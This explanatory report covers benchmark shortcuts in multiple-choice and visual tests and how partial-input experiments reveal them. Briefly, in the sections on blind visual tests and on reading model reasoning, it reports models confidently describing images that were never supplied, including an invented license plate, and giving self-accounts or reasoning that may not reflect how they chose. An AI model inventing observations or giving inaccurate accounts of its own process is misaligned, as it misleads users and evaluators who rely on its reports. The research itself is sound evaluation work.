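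The one-row experiment had no training step, and training can raise scores a lot by letting a model find regularities specific to one benchmark. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small model only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question. Chance is 10%, and the model scored 23% without special training and 41% after training on the options. The one-row scores of GPT-3 and OPT therefore don't show how much of RAVEN can be solved from a single row, since a trained model might score much higher.

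### A failed test doesn't clear a benchmark

Feng and colleagues built two deliberately broken versions of SNLI to show that a seemingly useless part of an example can hide a shortcut. In the first, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because it gets the same sentence with three different labels, but a model that also gets the premise can read the answer there.

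A premise-only test would catch that trick. In the second version, they therefore put one code word in each sentence, and only the combination gives the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

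Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word helps predict the label without the other. A benchmark like this would pass both partial-input tests and still be trivial.

The real SNLI has milder cases. A classifier got 70.1% of the labels right from the hypothesis alone, 74.6% when it also had the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% with the whole premise. Adding the noun gave a net gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of those examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". With the noun, the classifier correctly chose contradiction, and the most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at a camera.

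Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. The pattern also reflects a reasonable guess about photographs, like guessing that a row of numbers will continue in even steps. The distinction between a shortcut and a useful prior isn't always clear.

GPT-3's 12.4% on U-D with one row therefore doesn't show that RAVEN's U-D puzzles are free of shortcuts. Some shortcuts, such as the copying that can solve Distribute Three, need the complete rows. A one-row test can't detect copying because it removes the rows that the model would copy from.

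A benchmark can also pass a test for shortcuts because the test is too weak. GoldenSwag is a corrected version of the passage-continuation benchmark HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. The correction had removed cues that models use without such training, but many remained that a model could learn.

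### A successful test doesn't show that models ignore the rest

A language model trained on examples full of giveaways may still learn to do the task properly. Srikanth and Rudinger tested this with two copies of RoBERTa trained on SNLI. The copy given only the hypotheses reached 70% accuracy, while the copy given both the premises and the hypotheses reached 91%. They wanted to know whether the second copy used the premises or mostly relied on the same giveaways as the first.

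They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the right label changed. In one example, the hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking the ox through a green field, which makes the hypothesis false. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes it true. A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old label and score close to zero.

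The copy with both sentences scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% on the sixth, from neutral to entailment. (Each figure comes from 50 examples, so the 42% has a standard error of about seven points.) Its average over the 300 edited SNLI examples was 73%, compared with 16% for a word-counting model with access to both sentences. RoBERTa scored about 75% on another 300 examples from a related task, in which a third sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely.

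So the model mostly followed the premise, even on examples chosen because they contained giveaways. Its accuracy was below its usual 91%, perhaps because the giveaways still misled it sometimes, or perhaps just because edited premises are harder. Srikanth and Rudinger call successful partial-input tests "agnostic warning signs". Such tests show that a model could be ignoring the context, but a different experiment is needed to establish whether it does.

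Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, ran such an experiment without rewriting anything. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share two options but have different right answers. For example, the answer to one question might be "the sun" and the answer to the other "the rain", with both options offered each time, so a model that uses only the options can't beat 50%.

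Balepur and Rudinger collected 820 questions and compared how 12 language models ranked on them and on the original benchmarks. The rankings agreed closely. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions of the test, so only about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed places. They conclude that no model owed its high rank mainly to tricks with the options. That seems right, but the rankings would also agree if every model relied on the options to a similar degree. Counting how often a model answers both questions in a pair correctly would be more informative.

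This design would work very well for RAVEN, because a program generates the puzzles. Two invented prompts for a single attribute show how:

```
row 1: 1, 2, 3; row 2: 5, 6, 7; row 3: 3, 4,
row 1: 2, 3, 5; row 2: 1, 5, 6; row 3: 3, 4,
```

The correct answer is 5 for the first prompt (a steady rise) and 7 for the second (addition). If both prompts come with the same options, a solver that ignores the complete rows will give the same answer to both and get at most one right. GPT-3's accuracy on such pairs would have shown whether the expectations behind its one-row score still determined its answers once it had examples.

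### Four ways to answer from the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried to find out how a model can beat chance without seeing the question. They gave four open models, including Meta's LLaMA-2 and Mistral's Mixtral, only the lettered options from three benchmarks: HellaSwag, the exam benchmark MMLU, and ARC. ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the colored grids of the same name.

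In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models clearly beat the majority baseline, which always picks the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, where each question has four options. Unlike GPT-3 in the one-row condition, the models first saw 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format, so they could have picked up some cues from the prompt.

**Memorization** was the first possible explanation. The models might have seen the test questions in training and remembered the letter of each answer. To test this, Balepur and colleagues showed the question but made the options useless, by leaving them blank, omitting them or replacing all four with the correct answer, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Only one result was even slightly above the baseline. This rules out only the simplest form of memorization, because the test would not detect a model that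 had learned the questions with their options in a different order.

**Cues in single options** include words that usually appear in wrong answers. In this test, the models saw one option at a time and judged it true or false. To compare the results with ordinary multiple choice, the researchers converted these judgments into a score. If a model calls two options true and one of them is right, it gets half a point, as if it had guessed between them. If it calls every option false, it gets a quarter of a point. If it rejects the right answer and accepts another, it gets nothing.

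On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all the options together. This suggests that they also used cues from comparing the options, such as one even number among three odd ones. Results on HellaSwag were less consistent, since Mixtral and the small model Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

Models may be **inferring the missing question** from the options. Given "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", a reader might guess that the question was about renewable resources and choose trees. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. As a control, they gave it a random question from the same benchmark. Accuracy was higher with the invented question than with the random one in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were getting some use out of it.

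The questions LLaMA-2 invented for ARC were sometimes very close to the originals. Among 43 answerable questions that led it to the right option, 42% had the same meaning as the original. In a separate sample of 100, 28 matched the original, 57 were answerable but different, and 15 had no answer among the options. A person with a search engine answered the invented questions. The matching ones always led to the right option, but the answerable but different ones did so 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the roughly one quarter of cases in which the model had reconstructed the question.

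Another comparison separates knowledge from regularities in the benchmark. Balepur and colleagues trained T5, an older model with less pretraining, on the options alone. It stayed near the baseline on ARC but scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, well above LLaMA-2. They conclude that LLaMA-2's success on ARC came from its pretraining, while HellaSwag's options contain strong statistical cues, probably because people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. By Feng and colleagues' argument, T5's failure on ARC doesn't prove that ARC has no such cues, but it makes them a less likely explanation for LLaMA-2's success there.

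### Reading the reasoning

Newer models write out their reasoning, so researchers can look there for the strategies they use. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA (a set of graduate-level questions). All of them beat chance when given only the answer options, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC.

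Reasoning helped much less when the models saw only the answer choices. It raised accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the models also had the question. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer also added very little to its choices-only score.

The researchers then read 180 choices-only answers to ARC questions, half of them correct. The models recalled facts, eliminated false options, looked for patterns, tried to guess the question, and sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model tried to guess the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

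A model that guesses the right question will usually answer it correctly, so accurate guesses are bound to be more common among correct answers. The 83% therefore doesn't mean that most choices-only success comes from reconstructing the question. Answers that included an attempt to guess the question were no more likely to be right than the others. On ARC, relying on shallow cues was the only strategy clearly linked to the outcome, and answers that used them were more likely to be wrong.

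All of this assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. Models mostly kept the same answer with reasoning turned on, GPT-5 could identify a model's answer from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, and models either mentioned or reacted to odd changes in the options, such as a duplicate. These checks are sensible, but a justification made up afterwards could easily pass the first two, and the third used only 42 questions. The researchers treat the reasoning as "soft evidence".

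*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) gives more reason to be cautious about models' accounts of themselves. It asked models that read both text and images which version of a problem had produced their answer, then gave them that version alone to check the claim. On problems about the maximum flow through a network, reasoning only slightly reduced the share of claims that failed, from 42.6% to 38.6%.

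Changing the options tests a model's explanation for its choice better than reading the explanation does. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine and said it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also found in a kitchen, the model no longer found the right answer. This is only one case, but the result supports the model's explanation.

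### When success from part of the input is a flaw

Balepur and colleagues argue that answering correctly from the choices alone isn't always a problem. A model that works out what a science question must have been and then answers it is using scientific knowledge, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. *BenchMarker*, a tool for finding faulty questions (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), therefore reports a shortcut only if models pick the right option without the question and also fail to guess what the question was. This rule reduced the share of questions flagged as having a shortcut from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions.

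The drop may make the benchmark look better than it is. The same tool found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online, so a model that seems to infer a question could be remembering it. This more relaxed view also comes largely from one group. Rudinger is an author of all five papers cited here in its favor.

Chandak and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that any choices-only accuracy above chance casts doubt on whether a benchmark measures the ability to answer questions, because telling a right answer from wrong ones is easier than producing it. They recommend hiding the options from the model being tested and having another model compare its written answer with the correct one.

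Benchmark designers often accept accuracy somewhat above chance from the answer options alone. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) reports that models scored 67.4% to 71.8% this way, where chance is 50%, and concludes that high scores still require reasoning about the question. The figures support only the weaker claim that a model scoring 90% is probably using the question. It could be doing so through a shortcut that links the question to the options.

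Answering without the question is harder to defend on RAVEN than on science benchmarks. Science tests partly measure knowledge, so using it to reconstruct the question is close to the intended skill. Raven-style puzzles are supposed to need very little prior knowledge. If GPT-3 filled in a missing rule using learned patterns in number sequences, the guess was clever but bypassed what the test is meant to measure.

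### What carries over to a single row

The models in the 2023 experiments scored each option separately, so they could not use cues that come from comparing options. The zero-row control described earlier checks for cues within a single option, as the true-or-false test without the question does.

The memorization test needs a different form here because those models scored each option instead of naming a letter, so eight identical options would get identical scores. Researchers can instead generate new puzzles with RAVEN's own program and check whether the one-row scores stay as high. If they do, that would rule out remembered puzzles as the explanation, but not remembered descriptions of RAVEN's rules.

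A small model trained on single incomplete rows and their options could also be useful, because its score would roughly indicate how much information a real incomplete row and its options contain. So far, only the toy calculations have estimated this. The experiment wouldn't separate knowledge from regularities as neatly as T5 did on ARC, because RAVEN has thousands of training puzzles and the model would learn the benchmark's rules along with any flaws in the options.

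The closest equivalent of inferring the question is inferring the deleted rows. A model could write two complete rows that might have come before "3, 4", then solve the resulting puzzle. The control would use rows from a randomly chosen puzzle. If the model chose the right option more often with its own rows, that would be evidence that it can guess the rule from two items.

Comparing the guessed rule with the real one would need more care than with the science questions. A model is very unlikely to reconstruct a science question by luck, but RAVEN has only four relations, so a random guess about one attribute is right about a quarter of the time if the relations are equally common. As with the science questions, correct guesses about the rule will be more common among the right answers even if the model rarely solves puzzles by guessing the rule.

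## Answering visual questions without the image

Visual benchmarks can have the same problem as text benchmarks, because the wording of a question may give away an answer that should come from the image. Blind tests check for this by giving a model the question and any answer options without the image.

A blind test removes all evidence about a particular image, while the one-row condition removes only the complete rows that serve as examples. If a question asks how many chairs are in a room, a model without the picture has no evidence about that room, so it can beat chance only through general knowledge or regularities in the benchmark. For RAVEN puzzles, GPT-3 always received a text description instead of a picture. Deleting the complete rows still left a description of two of the eight figures, which is real evidence about the answer. Accuracy well above chance is therefore a warning sign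 in a blind test, but a good solver should achieve it in the one-row condition.

### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind test shows what a model can already answer without the image, but not what it could answer after learning the benchmark's regularities. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measure both by doing something that researchers normally avoid. Their advice is for benchmark designers, who can run the check before release:

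1. Give a text-only model (Alibaba's Qwen2, with 7 billion parameters) the questions and answer options without the images, and record its score.
2. Divide the test questions at random into five groups, called folds.
3. Train a copy of the model on the text and right answers of four folds, then score it on the fifth.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each fold, so that every question gets a score from a model that never trained on it.
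5. Subtract the first score from the second.

On multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Numerical answers earn partial credit for being close.

difference = score after training on the other folds − score before training

The score before training reflects what the model brought with it, and the difference reflects what it learned from the other test questions. These are the results in the revised version of the paper, with differences calculated from unrounded scores:

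| Benchmark | Subject | Qwen2 before training | Qwen2 after training | Difference | GPT-4o without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Rooms shown on video | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | Counts and positions of objects | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | Questions chosen to require the image | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 | – |
| Video-MME | Videos on many topics | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 | 46.6% |
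| MMMU | College-level questions | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 | 52.3% |

(The last column gives OpenAI's GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.)

VSI-Bench has patterns that Qwen2 could have learned. More than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. Other questions ask for the size of an object, and some kinds of object vary little in size. The dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. On CV-Bench, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that included them, while a bookcase was the closer object in none of its 42.

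On MMMU, by contrast, training hardly changed Qwen2's score, yet GPT-4o answered more than half of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that models succeed on MMMU without the images mostly because of knowledge from pretraining. In line with this, LLaVA-OneVision models with larger language models scored higher without the images on MMMU, but not on VSI-Bench.

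That explanation is plausible, but the near-zero difference depends on how one scores the answers. Counting right answers instead of averaging probabilities gives a gain of 5.4 points on MMMU. Qwen2 also trained on fewer than 700 of MMMU's multiple-choice questions in each round, compared with about 4,100 questions from VSI-Bench, so the amount of training may explain part of the contrast. A high score before this training could also mean that the model's earlier training data included the questions themselves, not just material on the subject.

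The method can still find regularities that an ordinary blind test misses. Before training, Qwen2 scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as guessing. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

These regularities can raise a model's score even if its developers have no access to the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video, on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates but about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Someone who saw only the first number would probably think the model had become much better at understanding space.

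### The same check on Raven-style puzzles

Hu and colleagues' experiment provides only scores from before training. If RAVEN's 14,000 test puzzles are spread evenly over the seven layouts, each layout has 2,000, enough to train on 1,600 and test on 400 in each of five rounds.

The difference score alone wouldn't separate RAVEN's rules from flaws in the answer options, since a model trained on incomplete rows would learn both. Running the check on two kinds of input would help:

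| What the model gets | Score before training | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | Whether the model's existing preferences happen to favor the right options | Regularities in the answer sets |
| Last row and options | What those preferences and the row achieve together | The same regularities, plus RAVEN's rules and how common each one is |

The scores before training would come from the zero-row and one-row conditions discussed earlier.

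The answer format also matters. A model trained only on RAVEN's original answer options, with all eight shown together, should score close to 100%, because the context-blind model did so with images. On I-RAVEN, the best possible score from the options alone is about 14% in the toy calculation. A trained model that scored much higher would be using something the calculation omits, such as a difference in length.

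Dividing the puzzles into folds at random can also inflate the gain, because similar questions may end up in different folds. When Brown and colleagues put all questions about the same scene into one fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only slightly, to 17.0 points. The inflation could be much larger on RAVEN, at least with decomposition. An attribute with nine possible values has only 81 pairs that can start a row, so 1,600 training puzzles would contain each pair about 20 times on average. The model could memorize the usual third value for every pair without learning a rule. Putting all rows that start with the same pair into one fold would prevent this.

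### High scores with no image

Much newer models also score high without the image. In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six visual benchmarks, three of them medical. They used the normal prompts, which mention an image or video, but attached neither. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

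Models often described the missing image in detail, which Asadi and colleagues call the mirage effect. On a separate set of questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave the license plate number of a car in a photograph that didn't exist.

The 70% to 80% figure is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, so it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images (47.9%) and scored 76.0% with them, a ratio of 63%. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, so guessing would give 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 45%. Guessing inflates the ratio even more on yes-or-no questions, like those in one of the medical benchmarks. If a model scored 75% on them with images, random guessing would score 50%, which is two thirds as much.

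GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects and better in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it responds as if it had an image, and answers more cautiously when told that it doesn't. This explanation is uncertain because they compared the prompts on only one model, and the new instruction also asked for a written reason. But the result shows that the wording of a blind test can change its score, so a low score after an instruction to guess is weak evidence that a benchmark requires its images.

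Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. The original model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its training data is unlikely to have included the questions. On new test questions, the trained model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

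A model that receives no X-rays can't be better than radiologists at reading them. The model had learned from 100,000 questions and answers which answers are usually correct on ReXVQA, and the radiologists presumably hadn't. So a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays. Subtracting the model's score before training, as Brown and colleagues do, would show how much of its success came from training on those questions.

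Other scores without the images reflect ordinary exam technique. *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese school exams, driving tests and IQ tests. Five commercial models averaged 51.5% without the images, compared with 25.9% for guessing and 72.7% with the images.

The researchers sorted two models' blind answers by the kind of reasoning they contained. Claude Sonnet 4 used knowledge of the subject or eliminated implausible options in 63% of its answers, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 78%. Gemini also described 253 of the questions as remembered, but the researchers could match only 56 of these to the original exam. Its answers were correct 54% of the time when it described the question as remembered, and 68% of the time when it used knowledge or elimination. As in the choices-only tests, these written explanations may not reflect how the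 model chose its answers, but they give little support to the idea that memorized answers explain most of the score.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

Benchmark designers can respond by deleting the questions that don't seem to need the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean for comparing a particular group of models. Each model answers the benchmark questions without the images, and the researchers delete every question that at least one model gets right. They can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any available training questions, and delete whatever it answers correctly. The original models then answer the remaining questions with the images.

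With three models and without the optional training step, B-Clean kept about a quarter of the questions in each benchmark: 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 240 of 1,042 in the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA.

This makes the benchmarks look worse than they are, because B-Clean would also delete most of a flawless benchmark. If three models guess independently among four options, the probability that at least one of them is right is:

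1 − (3/4)³ = 58%

Adding more models to the comparison would delete even more.

The scores on the questions left after filtering are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter can cause this because it keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. Whenever the model gives the same answer with the image, it is wrong again. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero.

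Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are relative and apply only to the models used in the filtering. They give more weight to the change in ranking on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, but the new gaps between them were about five questions on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, which could easily be noise.

Dang and colleagues used a more cautious filter, deleting only the 497 questions that all five models answered correctly without the image. Five models guessing among four options would all be right on about one question in 1,000, so luck can explain almost none of these deletions. The models' average score on the original exam pages fell by 3.9 points, and their ranking stayed the same.

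Neither filter has the control that Brown and colleagues use, which is to delete the same number of questions at random. They removed 54% of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters and retested the LLaVA-Video model that they had trained on similar questions:

| | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VSI-Bench | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 points |
| After filtering | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 points |

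Random deletion left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the widening depended on which questions were removed. An automatic version of the filtering widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points. On MMMU, automatic filtering did no better than random deletion, as one would expect if the benchmark has few regularities to remove.

Even with this control, it's unclear which questions to delete. Brown and colleagues compared the 200 questions that one automatic method would remove with the 1,000 that another would. Only 68 appeared on both lists, compared with about 39 expected from random selection. Filtering also changes what a benchmark tests. The hand-written filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

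RAVEN would probably change in a similar way. If models use the last row as the toy solver does, deleting the puzzles they can solve from that row would remove many Constant and Progression puzzles and leave mostly Arithmetic and Distribute Three. The remaining puzzles might be a better test of learning from examples, but scores on them wouldn't be comparable with existing RAVEN scores.

### A benchmark with low blind scores

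Visual questions can be made hard to answer without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) presented 522 tasks about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't directly show, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%.

The format is part of the reason, because models write their own answers and have no options to eliminate. Another model then checks the answers against a list of required facts. Most of the correct answers without the image came on questions with two possible answers. For example, one question was whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, and GPT-6 Astra correctly answered no without seeing the image.

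The model tried each task three times. Without the image, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. Someone who answered 77 two-way questions by flipping a coin, three times each, would be right at least once on about 67 of them and all three times on about ten. The results fit Guo and colleagues' view that the successes without the image are mostly guesses.

A different prompt might raise the 6.6%, however, because the blind test instructed the model not to guess and to say so if it lacked information. GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told the image was missing, which suggests that such instructions matter.

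A model can get a perfect score on a badly arranged multiple-choice test without seeing the images. Researchers demonstrated this with a test about the volume of objects made of blocks, in which they always put the right answer third among five options. Without any images, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 chose the third option every time and scored 100%.

Nobody had trained Gemma on this test, and its preference for the third option matched the layout by coincidence. GPT-3's preferences could also have matched RAVEN's right answers by coincidence, but not through the position of the options, because GPT-3 never saw them as a list.

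### Hiding only some of the images

The closest visual parallel to the one-row condition is a test that hides only some of the images. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 questions from 19 benchmarks that are meant to require several images. They found that one image was enough for 21.2% of the questions and that another 3.0% needed none.

Hiding every image wouldn't expose most of these questions, because a model does need one image to answer them. For the same reason, removing all the rows of a RAVEN puzzle can't reveal whether its last row gives away the answer. One needs both tests, and Cho and colleagues combine them in a recovery ratio:

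recovery ratio = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) ÷ (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

Across 23 models, the median ratio was 0.78 on questions the researchers had removed because one image or the text was enough to answer them, and 0.18 on questions they kept.

The same formula works for RAVEN, with rows in place of images. GPT-3 scored 36.8% on Center with one row and 77.2% with three, but its score with no rows is unknown. The earlier estimate that 38% of its margin was present from the start used the chance level in place of that unknown score. The ratio would be 46% if GPT-3 scored 3% with no rows, and 23% if it scored 25%.

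Deleting rows makes the prompt much shorter. Cho and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each hidden image with a plain gray one of the same size, so the number and order of the images stayed the same. In a text puzzle, one could replace every number in the complete rows with a placeholder of the same length in tokens. An unusual prompt might confuse the model, so it would help to try more than one placeholder. Cho and colleagues ran a similar check with images from other questions instead of gray ones, and the median ratios were 0.65 and 0.14.

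Hiding images can also show whether a model still relies on partial evidence when it has all the evidence. For three models that Cho and colleagues examined, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers given with all the images repeated an answer the model had given with just one. Wrong options chosen at random would have matched in 46% to 53% of cases. In weaker evidence from Dang and colleagues, 42% of errors made with the image repeated the answer given without it. With four options, random errors would match up to a third of the time, and a model might also choose the same wrong option for different reasons.

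This comparison could be run on RAVEN's existing puzzles by recording which option a model chose in each condition. If the model chose randomly among the wrong options whenever it got a puzzle wrong with all three rows, that choice would match its one-row choice at most one time in seven. A much higher rate would suggest that the model often keeps its guess from the last row even when the complete rows contradict it.

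## What people do with the answer options

People can also find the right answer by studying the options instead of the puzzle. White and Zammarelli (1981), in *Convergence principles*, suggested that in some multiple-choice intelligence tests, the options alone contain information about which one is right. They proposed three principles, stated in set theory, for deducing the answer from the options, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea.

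### Counting features

The four figures below are an invented example of how a puzzle's answer options can converge on the right answer. Each number is how many of the four have that size, shading or shape.

| Option | Size | Shading | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black circle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Small black circle | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Large white circle | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Large black square | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

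The large black circle is the best guess because test designers often make a wrong option by changing one feature of the correct answer, as RAVEN's generator did.

School exams have the same weakness. *Multiple-Choice Answers* reprints the options, but not the questions, from part of a 1998 Ohio graduation test. One set is 7000 kg, 0.0007 kg, 0.007 kg and 2 kg. Three of the four contain a 7, so the question probably involves 7 of something, and a conversion from grams is a reasonable guess. The answer is 0.007 kg. Converting in the wrong direction gives 7000, and misplacing the decimal point gives 0.0007.

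Psychologists call the trick with the figures counting. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, collected estimates of how many items in published matrix tests a person could solve by counting or similar tricks:

| Test | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Bochum Matrices Test Advanced | 35% |
| Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices | about 50% |
| A test for intellectual giftedness | 60% |
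| Naglieri Nonverbal Ability Test | 70% |
| Wiener Matrizen-Test | 75% |

On another 15% of the giftedness test's items, counting narrows the choice to two options. Someone who never looked at a matrix could therefore expect to score at least 67% on the test.

These percentages show what is possible, which may differ from what test-takers do. But they make RAVEN's original flaw look much less unusual. They also raise a question about the human scores on RAVEN, because the participants saw all eight original options and some could have used the same trick as the context-blind model.

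### Building the answer or eliminating options

Counting is an extreme case because it doesn't use the matrix. People more often use one of two strategies that rely on it. In constructive matching, a person works out the rules, pictures the missing figure and looks for it among the options. In response elimination, the person compares the options with the matrix and discards those that can't be right. For example, if the number of dots increases from left to right in every row, the person can discard any option with fewer dots than the middle figure in the incomplete row, even without knowing the other rules.

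*Preventing Response Elimination Strategies Improves the Convergent Validity of Figural Matrices* (Becker, Schmitz and colleagues, 2016) summarizes earlier research that tracked people's eyes and asked them to describe their thinking. People who use constructive matching spend more of their time on the matrix before they turn to the options. Those who eliminate spend more time on the options and look back and forth between the two more often. People seem to fall back on elimination when a puzzle requires them to keep more in mind than they can.

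According to *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* (Weber, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), there is broad evidence that constructive matching goes with higher scores and better validity. One kind of evidence is convergent validity, meaning that people's scores on the test agree with their scores on other tests of the same ability.

Constructive matching is linked to higher scores, but this doesn't prove that it causes them. People with higher general ability are more likely to use the strategy, and they would probably score higher anyway. A better test is to change the answer format while keeping the puzzles the same.

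### The same puzzles in three formats

Becker and colleagues tested 151 university students with 38 matrices. One group had no answer options and built the missing figure by clicking on symbols in a panel of 24, where the chance of hitting the right combination at random is about one in 17 million. The other two groups each chose from nine options. In one group, the wrong options broke the puzzle's rules, for example by leaving out a rule or applying it down the columns instead of along the rows. In the other, the wrong options were variations on the symbols in the right answer, such as every rotation of a half circle, with and without the squares beside it.

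The third column below, calculated for this report, shows the accuracy expected with nine options if people knew the answer as often as the first group did and guessed the rest of the time.

| Rules in the puzzle | Built the answer | Expected with guessing | Options that broke rules | Options that varied symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 68% | 62% | 65% |
| 2 | 47% | 53% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 | 41% | 48% | 57% | 57% |
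| 4 | 24% | 32% | 38% | 52% |
| 5 | 22% | 31% | 37% | 57% |
| All 38 puzzles | 44% | 50% | 54% | 58% |

The options made no real difference on puzzles with one rule. On puzzles with five rules, the third group was right 57% of the time, compared with 22% for people who had to build the answer. Guessing accounts for only nine points of that 35-point gap. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only two puzzles had five rules. Becker and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. If every wrong option broke every rule, the right answer would stand out, so most wrong options have to be partly right. The more rules there are, the more people can learn about the answer from the options.

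RAVEN puzzles have 6.29 rules on average. Many of these rules are easier than the ones in this experiment, but RAVEN's answer options could still help people a lot.

The second measure was the correlation between these scores and scores on other tests, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

| Format | Correlation with an intelligence test | Correlation with working memory tasks |
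|---|---|---|
| Built the answer | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Options that varied symbols | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Options that broke rules | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that removing the options makes the test more valid, but the evidence is weaker than their paper's title suggests. Only 96 of the students took the intelligence test, about 32 per format, so the difference between 0.61 and 0.53 could easily be noise. The 0.12 is clearly lower than the 0.61, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.45. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, scores agreed better with general ability when the distractors were designed to prevent elimination. The options that broke rules followed the same design principles, but surprisingly they had the lowest correlation here. Nobody recorded which strategies the students used, so we can't tell why from this experiment.

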